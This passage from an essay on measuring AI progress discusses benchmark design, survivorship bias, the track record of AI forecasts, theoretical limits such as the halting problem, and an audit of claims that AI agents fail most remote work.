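| 2 | 100 | 16 |
| 3 | 100 | 6 |

A reader of the refreshed list sees 100 unsolved tasks every year, and would see the same number if AI had solved only five of them. The original list shows the rate of progress, with AI solving half of the remaining tasks about every nine months.

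A fixed list also has a survivorship problem, because the tasks that remain unsolved are the hardest. Suppose that AI solves 50 of the 100 tasks in the first year and has a 20% chance of solving each of the other 50 in any given year. On average, it solves 60 tasks in the first year and only 8 of the remaining 40 in the second. The share of unsolved tasks that AI solves each year drops from 60% to 20%, even if AI is improving as fast as ever. To check for this, the author could add a new batch of tasks each year, chosen by the same rule, and compare how many in each batch AI solves within a year.

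The Remote Labor Index has kept the same 240 projects, so its rise from 2.5% to 15.8% can't come from easier projects. It keeps 230 of them private to prevent leaks into training data. Mazeika and colleagues also treat the projects as a fixed basket, like the one used for a consumer price index, and track how much cheaper the basket gets when AI does the projects it can.

This index may need to update its projects, just as price indexes update their baskets when people change what they buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows. The old projects are still right for measuring AI's progress, but over time they will represent less of what clients pay for.

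### How forecasts of AI's limits have fared

Many claims about what AI can't do are forecasts that it won't be able to do it soon. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

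Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, in March, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 METR software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. METR's November measurement of 27 hours suggests that she overcorrected, unless its newer tasks are much harder for AI than the old ones.

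Past underestimates don't prove that the next forecast will also be too low, partly because the errors aren't independent. One unexpectedly fast year makes every forecaster wrong at once. If n errors have a correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information about the average error as

n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Twenty failed forecasts from the same 18 months are closer to one surprise than to twenty.

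People also hear about failed predictions more than correct ones. When AI does a task that someone claimed it would never do, the claim becomes famous, but no similar event draws attention to a claim that is correct. Todd avoids some of this problem by scoring a set of forecasts from several groups, including some that were too optimistic.

The record is a good reason to make forecasts less confident. Someone who would have given AI a 2% chance of scoring above 90% on a test like FrontierMath within a year should now give such outcomes a much higher probability. But the record doesn't show that AI will soon master any particular task, such as judging which research project is worth doing. Forecasting that requires evidence about the task itself.

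### Limits that need no sample

A few claims about AI's limits don't depend on testing. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, we could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong, so the first program can't exist.

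The proof shows with certainty only that no AI system can make the right prediction for every program, and the same limit applies to any fixed procedure that people follow. An AI system could still be right about nearly every program that engineers actually write.

Missing information also sets a limit. Suppose 100 patients have identical medical records and 70 of them have a certain illness. A system that sees only the records has to treat them all alike, so it can be right about 70 of them at most. Harvey's legal benchmark had 17 criteria of this kind, which no system could have met. Time can also set a limit. If a drug trial has to follow patients for three years, a faster analyst won't shorten it.

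These limits depend on how the task is specified. The 70% limit, for example, disappears if the system can order a blood test. The limits also apply to people, since a doctor with only the same records would do no better. So they almost never support the claim people usually want to make, that a person can do something AI cannot, and evidence for that claim has to come from trials.

### Auditing a claim about remote work

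A common claim is that AI agents can't do most remote work to a professional standard. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that they "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". In June, Dunham's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported that agents rarely met professional standards on a Scale AI benchmark. The 97% figure comes from the first results of the Remote Labor Index and is out of date, but the Center still says that AI falls short on most of the index's projects. How much of this claim does the evidence support in December 2026?

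The claim is about all remote work, including the ongoing duties of salaried staff. The index covers only self-contained freelance projects, so it could support at most a claim about projects like those on Upwork.

Even for those, the index covers only 23 of the 64 categories. The selection criteria ruled out about 20, and the rest dropped out during collection and review. The criteria excluded some work that AI does well, such as writing, and some that it probably does badly, such as coaching and project management, so we can't tell which way these exclusions bias the score. Another filter clearly makes AI look weaker next to people. The index includes only projects with a human deliverable that a reasonable client would accept. This leaves out projects that a freelancer botched or abandoned, so the human success rate is 100% by design.

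In trials, Fable 5 passed 38 of 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of their kind, the true rate would probably lie between 12% and 21%. Judges agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time, so their agreement is little evidence that they recognized good work. The researchers rechecked the deliverables that had passed to catch false successes. If they didn't also recheck the failures, the scores are slightly too low.

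Elicitation was good by the standards of mid-2026, although the agents worked on Linux and so couldn't use Photoshop or Fusion 360, a common design program. More importantly, newer models have come out since. On BenchCAD, a test of the kind of computer-aided design that makes up a good part of the index, OpenAI reports 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 67.5% for Fable 5. The 15.8% is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what AI can do with these projects now.

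To put bounds on the claim for all Upwork projects in mid-2026, let s be the share that resembles those in the index. If Fable 5 would fail everything else, its success rate is 15.8% × s, and if it would succeed on everything else, it is higher by 1 − s:

| Share of projects like those in the index | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 6% | 70% |
| 60% | 9% | 49% |
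| 90% | 14% | 24% |

The first row treats all 64 categories as equally large, which they aren't. The highest possible rate falls below 50% only if s is above about 59%. If s is lower, we can't conclude that Fable 5 would fail most Upwork projects without assuming something about the categories the index left out.

The verdict depends on how the claim is worded. The 97% figure is wrong for current systems. There is strong evidence that in mid-2026 the best agent tested failed most projects of the kinds in the index. It is plausible that AI still can't do most of them, but the top score had almost quadrupled from 4.2% within months, so that needs a new test. Running a current model on the same 240 projects would show whether it still fails most of them. The claim about remote work as a whole is unproven, and testing projects drawn at random from the 41 missing categories would be more informative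 about it than any number of further tests on the 23 that the index already covers.
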